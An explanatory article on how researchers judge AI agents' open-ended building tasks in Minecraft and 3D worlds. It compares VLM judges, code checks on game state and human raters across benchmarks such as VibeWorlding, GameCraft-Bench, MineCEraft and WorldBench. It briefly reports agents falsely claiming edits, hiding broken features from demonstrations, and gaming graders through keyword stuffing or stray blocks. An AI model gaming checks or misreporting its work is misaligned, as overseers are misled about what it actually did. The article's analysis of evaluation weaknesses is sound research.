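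Zhang and colleagues conclude that a VLM judge is a good choice for creative tasks, partly because GPT-4V and the human raters agreed on which agents came first and second. They disagreed about the other two, which had similar scores. GPT-4V did not appear to favour buildings designed by its own family of models, since it ranked the plain GPT-4 agent last, while people ranked it third. The results support using GPT-4V to compare agents that differ clearly in ability, but they give much weaker support for relying on its verdict on a single building.

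### Why the solid houses lost points

The third agent designed its buildings from a picture of the outside. The picture had no cross-section, so GPT-4V sometimes wrote code for a house that was solid all the way through. Zhang and colleagues say this is why the agent only tied with the second one on functionality, despite scoring slightly higher on the other criteria.

A functionality criterion is better than a similarity score because it gives the judge a reason to mark down a house that nobody can enter. But GPT-4V judged the buildings from screenshots too. It could notice a missing entrance, or stone behind a hole in the wall. A solid house with a convincing door and windows would have looked functional, so the judge could miss the solid interior for the same reason that the agent built it, which is that screenshots show only visible surfaces.

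### Success as a yes-or-no question

Earlier in 2023, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues had tried a simpler form of VLM judging in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, which they called SuccessVQA (VQA stands for visual question answering). They gave Flamingo, a DeepMind model, eight frames from seven seconds of video and asked it a yes-or-no question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"

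Flamingo's image encoder learned by matching images with texts, much as CLIP's did. But Flamingo's language model uses features of the frames as it processes the question, rather than comparing two vectors as CLIP does, so information about how objects are arranged can affect the answer.

The method needed a lot of human work. People marked whether and when each attempt succeeded, and the researchers retrained Flamingo on these labels. They used 546,887 attempts for a simulated house alone. The retrained model did better than purpose-built success detectors on instructions and camera views that were missing from the training data, but first-person videos of everyday life were harder for it.

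Du and colleagues also combined the answers for separate clips into one verdict. For robot tasks that end in a particular state, such as inserting a gear, an attempt counts as a success only if the first clip shows failure and the last shows success. This excludes results that were there from the start or that the robot later undid. For tasks in the simulated house, one successful clip is enough. An abstract building instruction would need the first rule, since a palace should still be standing at the end. But the question "Did the agent successfully build a palace?" doesn't define a palace, so the verdict would still depend on how the model interprets the word.

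### How reliable are the judges of 2026?

The GPT-4o judge in MCU agreed with people much more often than MineCLIP did. The more recent *VibeWorlding* (Ning, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement with people on looser requests. Its agents build or edit 3D worlds by placing ready-made objects, and some requests give only a theme, such as "an eerie wasteland shrine".

Code first checks whether objects overlap or float. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judges whether the world is coherent and matches the request, and whether the agent chose suitable objects and edited the world correctly. A world passes only if it meets every requirement. Artists judged the same results without knowing which system produced them.

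| Verdict | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The world is coherent | 93.6% | 0.54 |
| The world fulfils the user's intent | 78.0% | 0.53 |
| The attempt passes overall | 83.4% | 0.54 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement, and c is the agreement expected if both judges kept their usual pass rates but assigned their verdicts at random. For the overall verdict, p = 0.834 and κ = 0.54 imply that c is about 0.64, so the automatic judge's agreement was a little over halfway from chance to perfect. Corrected for chance, its 93.6 percent agreement on coherence is no better than its 78 percent on intent. Only 322 of the benchmark's 6,828 requests give just a theme, so these figures mostly describe more specific requests.

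The automatic judge was better at ranking whole systems, and its ranking of 17 systems had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking. But its pass rates were often too high. GPT-5.5 passed 57.3 percent of the automatic tests but only 33.3 percent of the human ones. Human judges also failed agents for claiming to have made changes they hadn't made, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

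Ning and colleagues also used the automatic verdicts as a reward, and the results were much better than those of most similarity rewards. Reinforcement learning raised their larger model's pass rate, as judged by people, from 20.0 to 47.2 percent, and the smaller model's from 6.7 to 30.0 percent. These gains can't come only from exploiting the judge's mistakes, because people made the final assessment. The gains aren't all due to the VLM judge either, since code can check the results of a quarter of the requests against a known correct answer, and training was steadier on those.

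Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge scores consistently in *GameCraft-Bench*. In this benchmark, an agent programs a whole game from a description and submits recorded key presses and mouse movements that demonstrate it. The benchmark replays these inputs automatically, and GPT-5.5 scores frames from the replay against a hidden list of up to 24 requirements. When GPT-5.5 scored the same frames ten times for two types of game, the average scores had standard deviations of 0.0036 to 0.0050 on a scale from 0 to 1.

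Consistent scores can still be wrong. In a small comparison on three types of game, GPT-5.5 gave an average score of 26.0 out of 100 and people gave 22.7. The two were almost equal on card games, but GPT-5.5 scored idle games, which largely play themselves, at 41.7, compared with 32.9 from people. It was more than five points too lenient on both the amount of content and the artistic presentation, and almost six points too strict on how readable the screen was. These errors partly cancel out in the total. The leniency matters more for abstract instructions, because the amount of content and the presentation are a large part of what they leave to the agent.

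The agent also chooses which parts of its game to demonstrate, so it can leave out the broken ones. Luo and colleagues limit this problem by averaging scores across all demonstrations for qualities that should always be present, such as readable text. For a feature that only has to appear once, they use the highest score from any demonstration.

A judge's score may also reflect something other than what its label suggests. *MineAnyBuild* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to score Minecraft building plans, including their creativity. Any plan that the game couldn't execute got 0, so several smaller models had low creativity scores mainly because their plans were invalid.

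### Turning a vague request into checks

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that pairs 723 Minecraft building requests with code that checks the results without using images. The code receives the coordinates and material of every block that the agent placed, so it can check blocks that a facade would hide in an image.

The requests leave a lot open. One asks for the concrete frame of a two-storey building, with stairs and an upper floor four blocks above the lower one. Many different layouts would fit. An expert in construction engineering designed the types of request and worked out which requirements code could check:

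| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Material | Count the blocks of the right material in the whole building or in one part, such as the top layer |
| Size | Subtract the smallest coordinate from the largest along each axis |
| Rooms and exits | Search through neighbouring open spaces to count the rooms and find out whether each exit is reachable |
| No floating parts | Start at the ground and move from block to touching block, then see whether any block is left over |
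| Sensible order | Use the record of actions to check that, for example, the columns came before the roof |

The search for rooms would find none in a solid house. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check for its request. The best model, GPT-5 mini, succeeded on 39.6 percent of the requests. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering succeeded on about 90 percent of a subset of 25 requests.

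Turning a request into a list of checks loses some of its meaning. Lee and colleagues include a category of creative requests for properties such as asymmetry or several ceiling heights. The code treats a building as asymmetric if it doesn't exactly match its mirror image, so an ordinary house with one misplaced block passes.

Another request is to build the largest possible one-room cabin from 56 planks. The researchers' best answer is a hollow cube four blocks each way, because 4³ − 2³ = 56. Language models often found this solution, but none of the human participants did. However, a shell made of all 56 planks has no doorway. The checks for this type of request mainly cover materials and size, so they don't penalise a cabin that nobody can enter. A person who left a gap for a door may have understood "cabin" better.

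Lee and colleagues acknowledge that although a failed check proves the building violates a requirement, passing every check doesn't guarantee a good building. They also suggest using the checks as a reward. An agent trained that way could learn to add a stray block whenever a request calls for asymmetry, just as an agent trained on similarity can learn to stare at a cow.

### Reading the program and looking at the result

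*WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) combines images with evidence that the images don't show. Five language models each wrote a program that generates a floating island of blocks with ten regions, weather and seasons. No agent plays a game, but the grading problem is similar because the request describes what the island should contain without specifying its layout.

One model searches the program for the lines that create each required item, such as the cacti in the desert. Its quotation counts only if those lines really are in the program. Another model looks for the item in images of the running world, including close-ups taken by a navigating agent. A fixed rule then awards the points:

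points = p × (½c + ½v)

Here p is the item's value, c is 1 if the quotation is genuine and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if the item appears in a confirmed image and 0 otherwise. An item worth 2 points that is in the program but in none of the images earns 1 point.

Bakshi added checks on the visual evidence because simpler judges had made mistakes. In one case, the navigating agent photographed the volcano and labelled it as the swamp, so a model now has to identify each close-up without being told what it should show. In another, the visual judge reported falling rain in a series of images in which no pixels had changed. It also described images of the four seasons as identical when their colours differed. Code now measures movement and colour.

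The two kinds of evidence conflicted on 115 of 365 required items, or 32 percent. In 105 of these cases, the program contained the item but no image showed it, either because the item never appeared or because the camera missed it. To test how the judge scores items that are really missing, Bakshi removed five features from one world, some by deleting their code and others by leaving it in place but preventing it from running. The correct score for these features was 0 out of 7.11.

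| Evidence | Points still awarded |
|---|---|
| Program only | 5.44 |
| Images from fixed positions only | 1.67 |
| Program and images, half the points each | 3.55 |

Images alone worked best here. Adding the program made the result worse because unused code earned half the points. The images failed only on a blizzard, which the visual judge confused with ordinary drifting snow. Requiring both kinds of evidence would have reduced the combined score to 1.67, but it would have rejected every real item that the cameras missed. That risk is considerable, since the close-ups showed 42 items that the fixed cameras missed, and the fixed cameras showed 26 that the close-ups missed.

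Individual verdicts were also unstable. When Bakshi photographed and graded the altered world again, the verdict changed on seven of 32 unaltered items. The steadier results in *GameCraft-Bench* are averages over several games, and the judge received the same frames every time. Nobody compared WorldBench's verdicts with human ones, so the experiment shows how well the judge detects missing features but not how well it matches people's opinions of a world.

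Evidence from a program can be even easier to fake than an image. An early version of the benchmark searched for keywords, and a single line of code defining names like "pine" and "lava" scored as well as a complete world.

### Where researchers still use people

BASALT's human judges gave reasons for their verdicts, but at nearly five dollars per comparison, judging 100,000 training attempts this way would cost almost half a million dollars.

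To evaluate SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that plays many different 3D games, the SIMA Team (2025) uses human judges only for tasks that code can't easily check. Where the researchers have access to the game state, they use it. Most commercial games don't provide it, so for those they write programs that look for text or colours on the screen, such as a message that the player has collected an item. For some tasks, the message has to stay on the screen for several seconds, or the agent has to stop acting once it has finished, to avoid counting accidental successes.

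For the remaining tasks, five people rate each video, because raters don't always agree. If each rater is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 94 percent of the time. But all five watch the same video, so if it never shows the back of a building, their mistakes about the back won't be independent, and adding more raters won't help.

For training in new games, the SIMA Team replaced the raters with Gemini, which scores each video from 0 to 100. The researchers adjusted Gemini's instructions until its scores matched human preferences on a small set of attempts. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, the agent at first passed the threshold of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After training on its own scored attempts, it passed the threshold on every task.

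Gemini supplied both the training signal and these final scores, so the scores have the same weakness as MineDojo's success rates. A separate test is more convincing. The researchers gave a similarly trained agent step-by-step instructions for advancing through the game, and it got much further than the original agent, building a shelter within an hour.

### "Build a safe shelter for the night"

In Minecraft, monsters appear in the dark, so new players need somewhere to wait for morning. Suppose four agents receive the instruction "build a safe shelter for the night". The first builds a cabin with a torch inside and a closed door. The second builds the same cabin but leaves a two-block-high gap in the back wall. The third digs a burrow into a hillside, places a torch and seals the entrance with dirt. The fourth walks into an existing village house and shuts the door.

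These are the verdicts one would expect, not measured results:

| Attempt | Similarity score | VLM judge with a front view | Checks on the game state | Person watching a video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact cabin | High | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cabin with a gap | Equally high | Pass | Fail | Fail, if the video shows the gap |
| Burrow | Low | Probably fail | Pass, if the code includes the terrain | Depends on what counts as a shelter |
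| Village house | High | Pass | Fail, if the code checks who placed the blocks | Fail |

The CLIP similarity score can indicate that the agent is looking at something like a shelter. It can't distinguish the two cabins, because they look the same from the front. It also ranks the safe burrow below the cabin with the gap, which is unsafe.

A VLM judge can break the instruction into questions about walls, a roof, a door and light. With pictures from every side and from inside, it would have a good chance of finding the gap, and pictures from before the attempt would show that the village house was already there. A front view alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent fulfilled the instruction, so the judge should be allowed to answer that it can't tell. It can't give that answer if it has to choose between left and right.

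Code can use the game state to check whether a shelter keeps zombies out. It searches outward from the agent's position through every connected space large enough for a zombie, treating closed doors as walls. If the search reaches open ground, the shelter is unsafe. A second search, in which doors can open, checks that the agent can get out.

To judge both the burrow and the village house, the code needs the surrounding terrain and a record of who placed what. The agent made the burrow by removing blocks, so a list of the blocks it placed would contain little more than some dirt and a torch. The terrain alone makes the village house look like a success because it doesn't show who built it.

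The word "safe" needs a definition too. MineCEraft measures safety by whether a structure would stand up in the real world, so a cabin floating in the air fails, although zombies couldn't reach it. A check for protection from monsters has to account for every kind, or it may pass an unsafe shelter. For example, walls without a roof keep out zombies but not spiders, which can climb.

A more direct test is to leave the agent in its shelter until morning and check its health. One night isn't enough, because an agent in a bad shelter can survive by luck. If monsters get in through a gap in the shelter on 30 percent of nights, the agent has a 70 percent chance of surviving a single night. If the evaluator restarts the same saved game ten times and the nights are independent, its chance of surviving all ten is only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. Even surviving all ten nights doesn't prove that the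 agent built a shelter, since it might have spent them on top of a tall pillar.

**A person** watching the video may overlook the gap, but will probably notice that the fourth agent built nothing. The burrow is harder to judge, because one rater may consider it a clever solution and another may say that a hole in the ground isn't a shelter. A majority vote would only show which view is more common. The person who gave the instruction can settle the question, because they know whether they wanted to survive until morning or have a house they could keep using.
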